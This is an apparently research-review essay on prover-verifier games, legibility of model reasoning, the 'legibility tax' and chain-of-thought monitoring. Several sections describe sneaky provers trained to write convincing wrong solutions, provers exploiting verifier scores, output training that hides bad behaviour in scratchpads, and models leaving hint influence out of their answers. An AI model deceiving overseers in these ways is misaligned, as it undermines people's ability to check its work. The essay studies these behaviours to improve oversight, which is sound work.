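The idea comes from interactive proofs in complexity theory, in which a verifier with little computing power questions a powerful prover it has no reason to trust. Under the right rules, the verifier can settle problems it could never solve alone. Anil, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Learning to Give Checkable Answers with Prover-Verifier Games*, built a version in which both sides are neural networks. The verifier answers a yes-or-no question and earns reward for being right. The prover sends the verifier a message and earns reward whenever the verifier answers yes, whether or not yes is correct.

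A good verifier in this game is complete, meaning some prover can always convince it when the right answer is yes, and sound, meaning no prover can convince it when the right answer is no.

Whether the game leads to such a verifier depends on who commits to a strategy first. Suppose the prover does. Any pattern in its messages that separated true claims from false ones would help the verifier reject the false ones, so the prover does best by sending messages that carry no information. If both commit at once, they can get stuck: the verifier ignores the messages, and the prover then has no reason to make them useful. If the verifier commits first, before it knows which questions will come up, its best choice is a complete and sound rule, because the prover will respond to such a rule with real proofs. Anil and colleagues prove that in this verifier-first game, reaching an equilibrium is the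 same thing as having a complete and sound way of checking. (An equilibrium here is a pair of strategies that neither side wants to change, given that the verifier allows for the prover's response.)

They tested the idea on toy problems. In one, the verifier had to tell whether a small picture contained a plus sign of a particular colour, but could look at only part of the picture. The prover learned to send the location of the plus sign. When there was no plus sign of that colour, it sent the location of the patch that looked most like one, and the verifier rejected it.

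The researchers then froze the verifier and kept optimising the prover's messages against it. The verifier still rejected about 99% of false claims. A verifier trained with a purely cooperative prover rejected none of them, although it had been accurate in training. It may have learned to recognise a superficial feature that happened to accompany true claims, without checking the claims themselves.

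### A round of checkability training

Kirchner and colleagues adapted the game to written solutions of grade-school maths problems. Let $c(x,z)$ be 1 if solution $z$ to problem $x$ reaches the right answer and 0 if it doesn't, and let $v(x,z)$ be the verifier's score, from 0 to 1. For a prover $h$, the two conditions of checkability are then:

- *Completeness:* for every problem, the prover is right and the verifier accepts, so $c(x,h(x)) = v(x,h(x)) = 1$.
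- *Soundness:* for every problem and every prover $\pi'$ of the same model class, if $c(x,\pi'(x)) = 0$ then $v(x,\pi'(x)) = 0$.

Soundness covers only provers of the same class because the aim is to know whether one can trust solutions from a system of a certain size and training. Kim and Lee (2026), in *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, object to the definition of completeness. A model can be wrong about some problems and still write easily checked solutions to the rest, so they require only that the verifier accept the correct solutions. This matters when asking whether training for checkable answers reduces correctness, because if checkability includes correctness, every checkable model is correct by definition.

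No neural network meets either condition perfectly, so Kirchner and colleagues measured how often the prover was right, how often the verifier accepted correct solutions, and how hard it was to get the verifier to accept an incorrect one.

All the models came from OpenAI's GPT-4 family, and in the main experiment the verifier had a thousandth of the prover's pretraining compute. The researchers added 100,000 synthetic problems to a standard set and split the result in half, so that the prover and the verifier never trained on the same problem. Each round of training then went as follows:

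1. The researchers gathered solutions from the starting prover and from the provers of all earlier rounds, with equal numbers of right and wrong ones.
2. A fresh copy of the small model learned to score right solutions above wrong ones, using nearly the same pairwise formula as a reward model. The labels came from known answers, so human preferences played no part.
3. A fresh copy of the large model trained against this verifier. A prompt gave it a helpful or a sneaky role at random. In the helpful role it earned reward for solutions that were right and convincing, and in the sneaky role for solutions that were wrong and convincing.
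4. The new solutions joined the mixture for the next round's verifier.

The two roles share one set of weights and differ only in the prompt. The sneaky prompt asks for a subtle flaw, supposedly to help the user study. A trick that fools the verifier in one round appears in the next round's training data labeled "wrong", so the prover has to find a new one.

### Convincing first, correct second

The reward that worked best is called signed relative convincingness. The prover writes several solutions to the same problem in the same role, and $V'$ is the verifier's score for a solution minus the average score of the batch. The reward is

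$$R = \begin{cases} V' & \text{if } V' > 0 \text{ and the solution fits the role} \\ -V' & \text{if } V' > 0 \text{ and it does not} \\ -1 & \text{if } V' \le 0 \end{cases}$$

A solution fits the helpful role if it is right and the sneaky role if it is wrong. Kirchner and colleagues also tried a more obvious reward, correctness-gated convincingness, which gives a solution its raw score if it fits the role and −2 if it doesn't. Suppose four solutions have raw scores of 1, 0.5, −0.5 and −1. Their average is zero, so their $V'$ values are the same as their raw scores.

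| Solution | Score | Signed reward, helpful role | Signed reward, sneaky role | Gated reward, helpful role |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right, very convincing | 1 | 1 | −1 | 1 |
| Wrong, fairly convincing | 0.5 | −0.5 | 0.5 | −2 |
| Right, unconvincing | −0.5 | −1 | −1 | −0.5 |
| Wrong, very unconvincing | −1 | −1 | −1 | −2 |

Under the signed reward, a helpful prover gets a higher reward for a fairly convincing wrong solution than for an unconvincing right one. Even so, the signed reward trained better verifiers than the gated reward did. Under the gated reward, the prover quickly learned to write correct solutions in one role and incorrect ones in the other, and each role developed its own style. Throughout training, a tiny model could identify which role had written a solution. A verifier could therefore do well by recognising the style while learning little about mathematics, which is the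 same problem as the "tell".

The signed reward pushes both roles towards whatever the verifier finds convincing. Their styles became harder to tell apart each round, and by the last round the tiny model could distinguish them only slightly better than chance. The verifier then had to look for the error itself rather than rely on style. Kirchner and colleagues offer this explanation as a hypothesis, and they admit they may have tuned the gated reward badly.

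### What the theorem covers

Kirchner and colleagues also prove a version of Anil's result for written solutions. Their Theorem 1 assumes that a prover can be any deterministic function from problems to solutions. It also assumes that a solution that fits the prover's role always earns more reward than one that doesn't, and that among solutions that fit, more convincing ones earn more. Under these assumptions, an equilibrium of the verifier-first game is necessary and sufficient for completeness and soundness.

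In an equilibrium, the verifier gives no wrong solution a positive score and the helpful prover is right about every problem, because otherwise one of the provers could raise its reward. If the verifier gave some wrong solution a positive score, the sneaky prover could earn more by writing that solution, and the verifier would then make an error. If the helpful prover were wrong about some problem, it could earn more by giving the right answer.

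Under the theorem's assumptions, there is no legibility tax, because the helpful prover at equilibrium is right about every problem. Any tax must come from the considerable differences between those assumptions and real training. Language models choose their words partly at random and can't represent every function. Training isn't guaranteed to reach an equilibrium. The signed reward violates the theorem's assumptions, as the table shows. The proof also assumes that the verifier can reach zero error, which may be impossible for a model a thousand times smaller than the prover.

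Hammond and Adam-Day (2024), in *Neural Interactive Proofs*, show that even the original result depends on Anil's restrictions on the strategies available to each side. Without those restrictions, there are problems for which a valid way of checking exists but an equilibrium is neither necessary nor sufficient for finding it. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) adds that when the verifier is a person, they may misjudge even a prescribed check. The theorem is useful for choosing the rules of the game, but only experiments can show whether a trained model is legible.

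### Accuracy and legibility after training

For comparison, Kirchner and colleagues trained a prover for correctness alone, and it reached the highest accuracy of any model in the study. Its solutions grew longer as it began solving each problem in several ways, and late in training they became largely unintelligible, even when the answer was right.

To measure legibility, 75 contractors judged whether solutions were correct, with 45 seconds for each and no calculator or scratch paper. They saw right and wrong solutions in equal numbers and made about 16,000 judgements. As training for correctness went on, the contractors became slower and less accurate at judging the model's solutions. The decline was steepest on problems the model could not reliably solve, where checking matters most.

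With checkability training, by contrast, the helpful prover became more accurate each round, and people judged its later solutions faster and more accurately than its earlier ones. By the end, its solutions were as legible as the starting model's and far more accurate, but less accurate than those of the prover trained for correctness alone. Kim and Lee read the final accuracies as 60% for the helpful prover and 80% for the correctness-only prover, which makes the measured legibility tax about 20 percentage points. OpenAI says checkability training achieved half the accuracy gain of correctness training, which would put the starting model at about 40%.

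The verifiers also improved. Kirchner and colleagues attacked them with sneaky provers that shared no weights with the helpful one. After the initial round, no attack succeeded within 8,000 training steps against a verifier with a hundredth of the prover's compute. A verifier with a thousandth of the compute remained vulnerable to some attacks until the fourth round. They also tested best-of-n selection on batches with equal numbers of right and wrong solutions, and the verifier's top-scored solution was more often right in later rounds.

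The wrong solutions that still got through became harder to spot. In early rounds they contained several obvious mistakes. One from a later round had a single error. It divided 1,150 square feet of wall by 400 square feet per gallon of paint and got 3.25 instead of 2.875, which led to an answer of four gallons instead of three. Checkability training therefore also produces a model that is good at writing convincing errors. Those errors may help train other models to find flaws, but Hammond and Adam-Day warn that people could use such persuasive systems for manipulation.

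The later sneaky solutions may also have been harder for people to catch, but this is less certain. Ten contractors caught fewer of them in a pilot study that Kirchner and colleagues describe as potentially flawed. The contractors worked through the rounds in order over a month, so practice or fatigue may have affected the result.

### How weak should the verifier be?

Training went similarly for verifiers with between a thousandth and about a sixtieth of the prover's compute. With a ten-thousandth, training became unstable, and the provers' answers were inaccurate and illegible. One answer to a question about a father's age repeatedly said it would introduce "useful notations", then gave an amount in dollars. A verifier that weak may be unable to check anything.

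When the verifier was as large as the prover, the prover became accurate, but the verifier did not get harder to fool and people found the solutions hard to follow. Kirchner and colleagues suggest that a sneaky prover can more easily predict the mistakes of a verifier like itself, though they can't rule out poor tuning as the cause here either.

The effort model suggests another reason. In that model, training for a more skilled overseer reduces accuracy less but also produces less explanation. If so, solutions become legible to people only when the verifier needs roughly as much help as people do. Developers who replaced a small verifier with a better one might lose less accuracy but also lose the legibility they were training for.

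### When only convincingness counts

Kirchner and colleagues also ran the game without roles and without known answers in the prover's reward. The prover's only reward was the verifier's score, which is how RLHF normally uses a reward model. They call this iterative Goodharting because they expected the prover to exploit the score and planned to retrain the verifier each time.

In the early rounds, the prover's accuracy collapsed. The researchers stopped each round once accuracy fell below 20%, added the new solutions to the verifier's training data, and started another round. The collapse generally took longer to occur in later rounds, and against some medium-sized verifiers the prover eventually completed 8,000 steps without collapsing. Retraining the verifier on new exploits therefore works to a degree, as it does for reward models.

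Yet people were no better at judging the solutions after three rounds than at the beginning. This result also comes from the flawed pilot study, and a study with ten contractors could easily miss a modest improvement. Still, there is no good evidence that making a verifier hard to fool is enough to make solutions easy for people to check.

### Is the tax worth paying?

Easier checking may or may not justify losing twenty points of accuracy. Suppose people misjudge 15% of solutions from the checkable model and 30% of those from the model trained for correctness, and that each rate is the same for right and wrong solutions. These error rates are invented, but their ratio is close to the one OpenAI reported. For every 100 problems, people would then sort the solutions as follows.

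| Model | Right and accepted | Right but rejected | Wrong but accepted | Wrong and rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained for checkability (60% accurate) | 51 | 9 | 6 | 34 |
| Trained for correctness (80% accurate) | 56 | 24 | 6 | 14 |

People accept six wrong solutions from each model. They are half as likely to miss an error from the checkable model, but it makes twice as many errors. They also accept five more correct solutions from the model trained for correctness. On these numbers, legibility mainly keeps people from rejecting correct solutions, and a user who only wants correct answers would do better with the model trained for correctness.

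The comparison changes if the illegible model's errors are unusually convincing. If people accepted 60% of its wrong solutions, 12 would get through. Overseers have more reason to accept some loss of correctness in exchange for checkable answers if they fear that a model might produce misleading errors on purpose, or that training might select for them, than if they face only accidental mistakes.

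The size of the tax is also uncertain. Kirchner and colleagues think they may have overestimated it, because their prover had to reason and explain in the same text, so pressure to be legible also constrained how it worked out the answer. Kim and Lee likewise suspect that a main cause of the tax was having no separate reasoning step before the proof. Letting one model solve the problem and another rewrite the solution might avoid the tax.

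Another difficulty is that the model trained for correctness was more legible early in training, so stopping it sooner would have given up some accuracy for some legibility. Kirchner and colleagues acknowledge this and say they know of no principled way to decide when to stop. Without a comparison at equal accuracy, it is hard to tell how much of the legibility came from the game and how much from training the model less far.

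The tax could also be larger on other problems. The experiment used one set of easy problems with fairly standard solutions. It also needed known answers, which many of the problems people would most want help checking don't have. Kirchner and colleagues hope that legibility learned on problems with known answers will carry over to problems without them, but they did not test this.

When Kim and Lee tried to reproduce the game, it fell further short of training for correctness. They trained a Llama 2 prover with 7 billion parameters against a verifier with 1.5 billion, also on grade-school maths. Training for correctness raised the prover's accuracy from 9.6% to 57.0%, but the game raised it to only 22.3%, a gain about a quarter as large. As in the original experiment, the helpful prover's accuracy fell during the later part of a round.

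Kim and Lee changed the learning algorithm, the reward scaling and the prompts, among other things, and they gave the sneaky prover the right answer so it knew what to avoid. They also stopped in the fourth round, when the sneaky prover could no longer catch up with the helpful one, and they did not measure legibility to people. Their result is good evidence that the loss of correctness was not limited to OpenAI's models, but it doesn't give a reliable estimate of the size of that loss.

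### Helping a weaker model can raise accuracy

Lee, Abbasloo and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Correctness*, found no loss of correctness with a different kind of reward. They cut off a 7-billion-parameter model's reasoning at a random point, between 30% and 90% of the way through, and asked a 3-billion-parameter model to finish the problem. The larger model earned reward if the smaller one reached the right answer, and this counted ten times as much as the larger model's own answer being right.

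| Test | Before training (%) | Rewarded for correctness (%) | Rewarded also for usable reasoning (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 (competition problems) | 71.0 | 76.2 | 77.0 |
| GSM8K (grade-school problems) | 89.1 | 89.4 | 92.0 |
| AIME 2024 (harder competition) | 9.8 | 11.6 | 14.8 |
| AMC 2023 (competition) | 46.2 | 52.8 | 53.5 |

The gains are mostly small, but they all go against the idea that clear reasoning must reduce accuracy. An explanation that helps a weaker model may also help the stronger model avoid mistakes in its own reasoning.

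Unlike a reward for convincingness, this reward requires the smaller model to reach the right answer. A persuasive wrong solution therefore normally gets no reward, which makes the reward a further test of correctness. The training also has no sneaky role, and Lee and colleagues did not ask whether the smaller model, or a person, could recognise a wrong solution. They show that reasoning can become more useful to a weaker model without becoming less accurate, but training to make wrong solutions recognisable might still reduce accuracy.

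### From answers to proofs and programs

Unlike grade-school problems, proofs have no final answer to check apart from their reasoning. In *DeepSeekMath-V2*, Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) trained a model to write olympiad-level proofs, using a second model's verdict as the reward. This second model, the verifier, was trained to predict the grades that mathematicians had given a sample of proofs: 1 (complete and rigorous), 0.5 (sound but with minor errors or gaps) or 0 (fatally flawed).

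The verifier could earn full reward by giving a bad proof the right grade for an invented reason. Shao and colleagues therefore trained another model to check whether the flaws the verifier reported were real. This raised the average quality of the verifier's analyses from 0.85 to 0.96 without making its grades less accurate.

As the prover improved, its errors became harder to find, and the verifier needed new training data. The researchers ran the verifier many times on each new proof. If enough analyses found a flaw that was confirmed on checking, the proof got the lowest grade those analyses supported. If no analysis found a genuine flaw, the proof was labeled correct. In the last two rounds, this procedure replaced human graders entirely. A flawed proof would have entered the training data labeled as correct if every analysis missed the flaw, though spot checks showed good agreement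 with experts.

The finished model, using a lot of computation per problem, solved five of the six problems of the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad. On the 2024 Putnam competition for undergraduates it scored 118 out of 120, where the best human score was 90. Human experts graded these proofs. Outputs selected for a verifier's acceptance can therefore also have very high true quality, even without known final answers.

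This case is easier than the one that worried Kirchner and colleagues, partly because rigour and completeness are part of a proof's true quality, so effort spent on spelling out a step isn't wasted. The verifier was also as capable as the prover. In the grade-school experiment, an equally large verifier did not get harder to fool, but DeepSeek's verifier could reason at length and vote over many attempts. Shao and colleagues did not measure how easily people could check the proofs. A strong verifier may reduce the prover's need to explain its steps, so we can't assume that people could check them easily.

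Hammond and Adam-Day ran a related experiment on programs. They took pairs of solutions to coding problems and had a model insert a subtle bug into one solution in each pair, typically by changing about seven characters. GPT-4o acted as the prover, and the smaller GPT-4o-mini acted as the verifier, which had to decide whether a program met its specification. Every version of the game made the verifier somewhat more accurate than a verifier trained alone. The best version, which let the verifier ask questions over several turns, improved accuracy by around 11%.

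Some of this advantage may reflect a weak baseline, since a change to the training method made the verifier working alone much more accurate. The experiment also doesn't measure a legibility tax, because the prover argued about existing programs and never had to write a correct one. The experiment does suggest that letting an overseer ask questions can be a better use of a strong model than making it put everything into a single explanation.

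### Readable and effective reasoning

Many recent models write a long reasoning trace before they answer. Developers usually train these models for correct final answers, so the traces show how legible reasoning is when nobody selects for legibility.

Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito (2026), in *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models*, gave two small models longer and longer portions of such traces and recorded how often they reached the right answer. Across more than 84,000 traces from 12 models, traces from more accurate models tended to help the small models less (correlation −0.39). GPT-OSS-120B had the highest accuracy, 81%, but ranked eleventh for helpfulness.

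This tendency has large exceptions. Kimi-K2-Thinking was the third most accurate model and wrote the most helpful traces. A rank correlation calculated from the 12 models' overall standings is only about −0.17, which is very weak evidence of a general conflict. The models also differ in much more than accuracy, so the comparison can't show that training for correctness made any of them less legible.

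In mathematics, more helpful traces were easier for a small model to check. When Roytburg and colleagues planted errors in the traces, helpfulness correlated at 0.90 with the share of the small model's objections that were justified. On graduate-level science questions, the relationship disappeared once they controlled for trace length. They suggest that the small model lacked the facts it needed, which clear steps can't make up for.

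They also used three open reward models to score traces that reached the right answer, and the scores were almost unrelated to helpfulness. Training with these reward models would therefore do little to favour reasoning that a weaker overseer could use.

Whether readable traces make the best training data is a separate question. In *Do Cognitively Interpretable Reasoning Traces Improve LLM Performance?*, Bhambri, Biswas and Kambhampati (2025) fine-tuned four small models on questions about which events happened at the same time. They compared training on the reasoning of DeepSeek's R1 model, summaries of it, explanations written afterwards, and short program-generated traces that were certain to be correct. Training on the R1 reasoning gave the highest accuracy for three of the four models. The program-generated traces did worse than the summaries and the explanations.

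People rated the traces in almost the opposite order. Twenty-five participants rated each kind of trace, and they gave the R1 reasoning 3.46 out of 5 and the program's traces 4.84 for being able to follow every step. A companion paper, *Interpretable Traces, Unexpected Outcomes* (2025), concludes that making traces correct, like making them readable, can limit accuracy. A plausible reason is that the long R1 traces contain checks and false starts that a model can learn from, while tidy traces omit them.

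If this holds more widely, developers who train only on the most readable reasoning will get less accurate models. But the study covers one kind of question, and the traces differ in length and content as well as readability. Participants also saw only five examples each and rated how well they could follow them. Bhambri and colleagues did not test whether participants could tell a wrong trace from a right one, so the ratings measure only how easy the reasoning seemed to judge.

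## Can a model find the answer first and make it checkable afterwards?

Mathematicians usually find a proof in rough notes and write a clean version later, but the prover in the original game had to do both in a single text. Kirchner and colleagues therefore suggested, as future work, training a second model to translate the rough working into a well-written proof, without training the working itself to be legible. This might protect accuracy. They also feared that legibility training on the working could make a model more likely to hide its intentions.

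Kim and Lee built such a system in February 2026 and called it a decoupled prover-verifier game.

### A solver, two translators and a verifier

The game has four roles:

- The *solver* answers the problem. Kim and Lee train it only for correct answers and then leave it unchanged.
- The *faithful translator* receives the problem and the solver's working, and writes a step-by-step solution with the same final answer.
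- The *sneaky translator* also receives the correct answer, and writes a convincing solution that ends in a different one.
- The *verifier* reads the problem and a written solution, and estimates the probability that the answer is correct.

The two translators are one model with two prompts. "Faithful" means only that the final answer matches the solver's. The model is also prompted to give the same reasoning, but the reward doesn't depend on whether it does.

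Let $s(x)$ be the solver's working on problem $x$ and $\tau(s(x))$ the faithful translation. As before, $c$ is 1 for a right answer and $v$ is the verifier's score. Checkability now requires:

- *Completeness:* for every problem, if $c(x,\tau(s(x))) = 1$ then $v(x,\tau(s(x))) = 1$.
- *Soundness:* for every problem and every possible solution $z'$, if $c(x,z') = 0$ then $v(x,z') = 0$.

The original definition of completeness also required the prover to be right about every problem. Suppose a solver answers 57 of 100 problems correctly. The verifier accepts the translations of those 57 answers, and it rejects the other 43 and every other wrong solution anyone could write to any of the 100 problems. This system fails the original definition but is perfectly checkable under the new one. The new definition suits an overseer, who usually wants to know which answers to trust.

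Kim and Lee prove that the verifier-first game is at equilibrium exactly when the translator keeps all the solver's answers and the verifier is complete and sound. In theory, then, making the answers checkable does not reduce their accuracy.

### When the solver is wrong

A faithful translator must sometimes write up a wrong answer from the solver. In the theoretical game, its reward still rises with the verifier's score, so on those problems both translators are rewarded for getting a wrong answer accepted. The theorem still holds because a perfectly sound verifier rejects both write-ups. With an imperfect verifier, the faithful translator could learn to make the solver's mistakes look right.

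Kim and Lee use a different reward in practice. The translator writes four versions of each solution, and $v'$ is a version's verifier score after rescaling the four scores to have mean 0 and standard deviation 1. If the version keeps the solver's answer, the faithful translator's reward is

$$R = \begin{cases} v' & \text{if } v' > 0 \text{ and the solver is right} \\ -v' & \text{if } v' > 0 \text{ and the solver is wrong} \\ -2 & \text{if } v' \le 0 \end{cases}$$

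A version that changes the answer also gets −2. The minus sign in the second line penalises the translator for making a wrong answer convincing, which should push it towards write-ups that leave the error visible.

The flat penalty in the third line works against this. Suppose four versions of a wrong answer have $v'$ values of 1.34, 0.45, −0.45 and −1.34. Their rewards are −1.34, −0.45, −2 and −2, so the version just above average gets the highest reward and the two least convincing get the lowest. With four versions, $v'$ can't exceed about 1.73, so an above-average version always gets a higher reward than a below-average one. On balance the reward still favours convincing write-ups of wrong answers, though less strongly than those of right answers. Giving all four versions a reward of $-v'$ would remove the problem.

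Some such pressure seems necessary, because models rarely indicate that they have failed without it. For *The Open Proof Corpus*, Dekoninck, Petrov and colleagues (2025) had expert judges grade more than 5,000 model-written proofs of competition problems. Only 114 of the more than 1,700 incorrect solutions included a statement that the model could not solve the problem, and OpenAI's o3 wrote 109 of those.

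### Accuracy survives, but legibility is untested

Kim and Lee used the same small models as in their run of the ordinary game. They trained on 16,000 grade-school maths problems and tested on 1,024 others.

| System | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| Base model | 9.6 |
| Solver trained for correctness | 57.0 |
| Solver and faithful translator | 56.9 |
| Ordinary prover-verifier training | 22.3 |

The translator preserved 99.8% of the solver's answers, and the gap between 57.0% and 56.9% is a single problem. The sneaky translator needed more training steps in the second round to find convincing errors, which suggests that the verifier had become harder to fool.

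The preserved accuracy is less impressive than it looks because the prompt gives the translator the solver's final answer and tells it to end with that answer. A translator that deleted all the working and copied the answer would score 57.0%. The system therefore avoids the legibility tax only if its write-ups are legible, which Kim and Lee did not test with humans. They report that the write-ups generally became shorter and more structured over the rounds. They saw little improvement with an even smaller verifier.

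One of their printed examples gives reason for doubt. A library lent 42 books yesterday and three times as many today, and the question asks for the total, which is 168. The solver calculates 42 × 3 = 126 and then 126 + 42 = 168. The translator's long first-round version includes both steps. By round eight, the faithful translator states that yesterday's figure was 42 and today's was 126, then gives the answer as 168 without showing the addition. The sneaky translator's round-eight solution has almost the same two steps but gives the answer as 126. A hurried reader who checks only whether the answer matches the last line of working would accept the wrong solution and reject the right one.

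Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues (2025) distinguish between reasoning that a person can follow and reasoning with good coverage, which contains everything a person would need to reach the same output. The round-eight solution is easy to follow but has a gap in coverage. One example can't show how common such gaps are, but the training gives some reason to expect them, because a verifier that can do the addition itself doesn't need it written out.

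### What caused the tax?

The decoupled system was more accurate than the ordinary game as Kim and Lee ran it (56.9% against 22.3%). They argue that in the ordinary game one model has to be both correct and checkable, and that these two goals interfere. But separating the models changed several other things too, so the gap doesn't show whether their explanation is right.

Kim and Lee suspect that another main cause of the tax was that the ordinary prover had no private space to reason, which the solver provided. If so, a scratchpad hidden from the verifier may be enough to fix the problem without a separate translator. Kim and Lee leave it to future work to give the ordinary prover such a scratchpad and see how much of the gap disappears.

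Kirchner and colleagues suggest sharing weights with a sneaky model as another possible reason why their helpful prover became less accurate towards the end of each round. Practising wrong solutions in the sneaky role may make the model worse at finding right ones in the helpful role. The faithful translator also shares weights with a sneaky one, but it can copy its answer from the solver, so any such damage would lower the quality of its explanation without changing its measured accuracy.

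The rewards also differ. In the original game, a fairly convincing wrong solution could earn the helpful prover more than an unconvincing right one. The faithful translator always receives the full penalty if it changes the solver's answer. Some of the tax may therefore come from the original game's reward, which developers could change without separating the models.

### Reasoning models already think before they write

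Reasoning models, which write a long scratchpad and then a short, clean answer, resemble the decoupled system, except that one model does both jobs. Nobody has repeated the legibility-tax experiment on them with a proper comparison, but several findings are relevant to whether the tax would persist.

Rewarding a model for a readable scratchpad can make its answers worse. Training for correct answers had led DeepSeek's reasoning models to mix languages in their scratchpads, so the developers added a reward for keeping to one language. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) reports that, in a test on a 7-billion-parameter model, results with this reward were similar in mathematics and slightly worse in coding. The loss was small, but keeping to one language is also a very modest readability requirement.

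Developers can instead apply the pressure only to the final answer, but this may still affect the scratchpad if the same model writes both. *Output Supervision Can Obfuscate the Chain of Thought* finds that training a model to produce safe-looking outputs can make its scratchpad look safe too, even when the scratchpad contains bad behaviour. Kim and Lee's design avoids this because training the translator can't change a separate solver.

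The tax may also reappear in the translation step. Dekoninck and colleagues checked whether models that correctly answered problems with known final answers had also given valid proofs. Requiring a valid proof lowered Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy by only 8% but o3's by almost 30%, although the two models had similar accuracy on final answers. When a model reaches the right answer by a guess or a flawed argument, the translator must find a valid argument itself or write something that looks like one.

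A decoupled system could keep all of its solver's accuracy and still lose correct answers when a strict verifier rejects their explanations. Kim and Lee's accuracy figures would not show this loss, and their paper doesn't report how many correct solutions the verifier accepted. The difference between Gemini and o3 suggests that the loss need not be large.

Training can also reward the explanation directly. Shao and colleagues had their proof-writing model assess each proof after writing it. The verifier's grade for the proof made up 76% of the reward and the quality of the self-assessment made up 24%, so the model received more reward for admitting a real flaw than for denying it. The model later wrote excellent proofs, as the previous section described. But Shao and colleagues did not train a matching model for final answers alone, so their results don't show whether learning to write rigorous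 proofs reduced its accuracy.

### An explanation need not show how the model found the answer

The main objection to translation is that an explanation written afterwards may have little to do with how the model reached its answer. Kirchner and colleagues accept this, and they distinguish legibility from explainability, either of which a model can have without the other. Legibility lets an overseer verify a solution, while explainability gives an account of the model's reasoning, whether or not that reasoning was correct.

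Models often write reasons for an answer they have already reached. *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* (Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) tested five small models on four kinds of yes-or-no question. On three of them, a simple classifier could usually predict the final answer from the model's internal activations before the model wrote any reasoning. The classifier did worse on the fourth, logical deduction, where written reasoning generally helped the models most. The researchers then altered the activations to push the models towards wrong answers. Some of the resulting explanations included invented facts, such as Lionel Messi being a basketball player. Others stated true facts but drew a conclusion that did not follow from them.

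An overseer who knows the subject can catch both of those faults by reading the explanation, but omissions are harder to catch. For *Why Models Know But Don't Say*, Young (2026) gave 12 open-weight reasoning models multiple-choice questions with misleading hints, such as a professor's opinion or a supposedly leaked answer. In 10,506 cases the model chose the wrong answer that the hint suggested. Young then searched the scratchpad and the written answer for words connected with the hint.

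| Where hint-related words appeared | Share of cases (%) |
|---|---|
| Scratchpad only | 55.4 |
| Scratchpad and answer | 32.4 |
| Answer only | 0.5 |
| Neither | 11.8 |

The share of scratchpad-only cases ranged from 19.6% for Qwen3.5-27B to 94.7% for Step-3.5-Flash. The overall figure is probably somewhat inflated, because scratchpads are much longer than answers and some of the search words, such as "source" and "pattern", are common. Even so, it would be unwise to treat the written answer as a record of what influenced the model.

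*Is Long-to-Short a Free Lunch?* (Yang, Wu and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar mismatch, in which a model writes in its scratchpad that it is guessing but presents the guess in its answer as a derivation. Such mismatches became more common when the researchers told models to skip their reasoning or keep it short. Shortening the scratchpad to save computation may therefore make the final explanation a worse guide to what the scratchpad contains.

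### When is checking the answer enough?

If the overseer only wants to know whether an answer is right, it doesn't matter how the explanation was produced. A proof can be valid even if the model guessed the theorem before proving it, and an engineer who can test a program against a complete specification doesn't need to know how the model thought of it. Translation suits these cases, provided the translator's arguments are easy to check.

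For other purposes, the overseer needs to know how the model reached its answer. A teacher may want to know whether a model used a leaked answer key, and a sound argument for the right option would not show that. A developer may want to know whether a model that solved one problem will solve the next, or whether it is pursuing an aim it has not stated. The process also matters when an answer has no short checkable argument, because the overseer then has to rely partly on the method.

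OpenAI's *Evaluating chain of thought monitorability* reports that in almost every setting it studied, monitoring a model's scratchpad was substantially more effective than monitoring only its actions and final outputs. It also found that a smaller model that reasons for longer can match a larger one that reasons briefly, while being easier to monitor. This requires extra computation, which OpenAI calls a monitorability tax. An overseer who accepts this tax can keep the accuracy, whereas the original legibility tax was a loss of correct answers.

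A translated system can serve both kinds of purpose if its developers keep the solver's scratchpad alongside the write-up. Outside overseers may not have access to the scratchpad. Roytburg and colleagues left leading commercial models out of their study because the companies released only summaries of the reasoning.

Having the full scratchpad doesn't guarantee understanding either. In *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026) measured how much each step mattered by restarting a model from that point 50 times and counting how often it reached the same final answer. In one geometry solution, the model looked for its own mistake in two steps with almost the same wording. The first didn't change the chance of reaching the final answer, while the second raised it from about 52% to 94%. Other models were poor at identifying the important steps from the text. Special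 training helped them considerably with solutions that ended in a wrong answer, but much less with correct ones.

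## Are there correct answers that no overseer can easily check?

Kim and Lee's translator kept nearly all of the solver's answers on grade-school problems, which all have solutions short enough to write out. But if some correct answers have no short explanation, a translator can't help with them. Selecting for checkability would then exclude those answers instead of changing how the policy writes them.

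### Checking and producing

Most hopes for oversight start from the idea that checking an answer is easier than producing it. *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* gives the example of a sudoku, which takes a long time to solve but very little time to check. In complexity theory, NP is the class of yes-or-no problems in which every "yes" has a proof that a computer can check quickly, meaning in a time that grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. Most researchers believe that some problems in NP cannot be solved quickly, but nobody has proved it. Jan Leike applies the same idea to oversight in *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*, arguing that a person who would struggle to find a bug in a large code base can much more easily confirm one that a second model points out.

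In *Verification Is Not Easier Than Generation In General*, John Wentworth argues that the intuition that checking an answer is easier than producing one comes from a biased sample, because the complexity class NP contains only problems whose solutions are easy to check. His counterexample is writing a program that halts, or eventually stops running. This is trivial to do, but no procedure can tell for every program whether it halts. He thinks everyday experience is also misleading, since people mostly outsource work they can check. In *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano*, he traces much of his disagreement with the alignment researcher Paul Christiano to whether checking is generally easy. If it is, people can delegate almost anything to AI.

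One commenter replies that the person asking can reject any program that doesn't obviously halt. This selects for checkability, and here it loses almost nothing, because countless programs halt and the person needs only one.

Selecting answers that are easy to judge can do much more harm when the question has a single correct answer. Suppose an engineer asks whether a particular program will run forever, and the correct answer is yes. There may be no proof that it will. If every program that runs forever had a proof in some reliable formal system, a computer could answer the question for any program by running it while searching through all possible proofs, until the program stopped or a proof turned up. Alan Turing showed in 1936 that no procedure can answer it for every program. So there are correct answers that no overseer can check, and their practical importance depends on how many useful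 answers resemble them.

Security is a likely source of such answers, because a secure program must withstand every possible attack. Wentworth argues that writing secure software is easier than verifying that someone else's software is secure. The same commenter answers that an overseer can easily confirm a reported vulnerability, if necessary by having someone try the attack. The commenter also looked at entries in a contest for code with hidden flaws, and judged that laypeople could recognise the flaws quickly once someone pointed them out. This supports Leike's plan, but only for flaws that the critic finds. A critic's failure to report a flaw is good evidence of safety only if the critic would probably have found a flaw if there were one.

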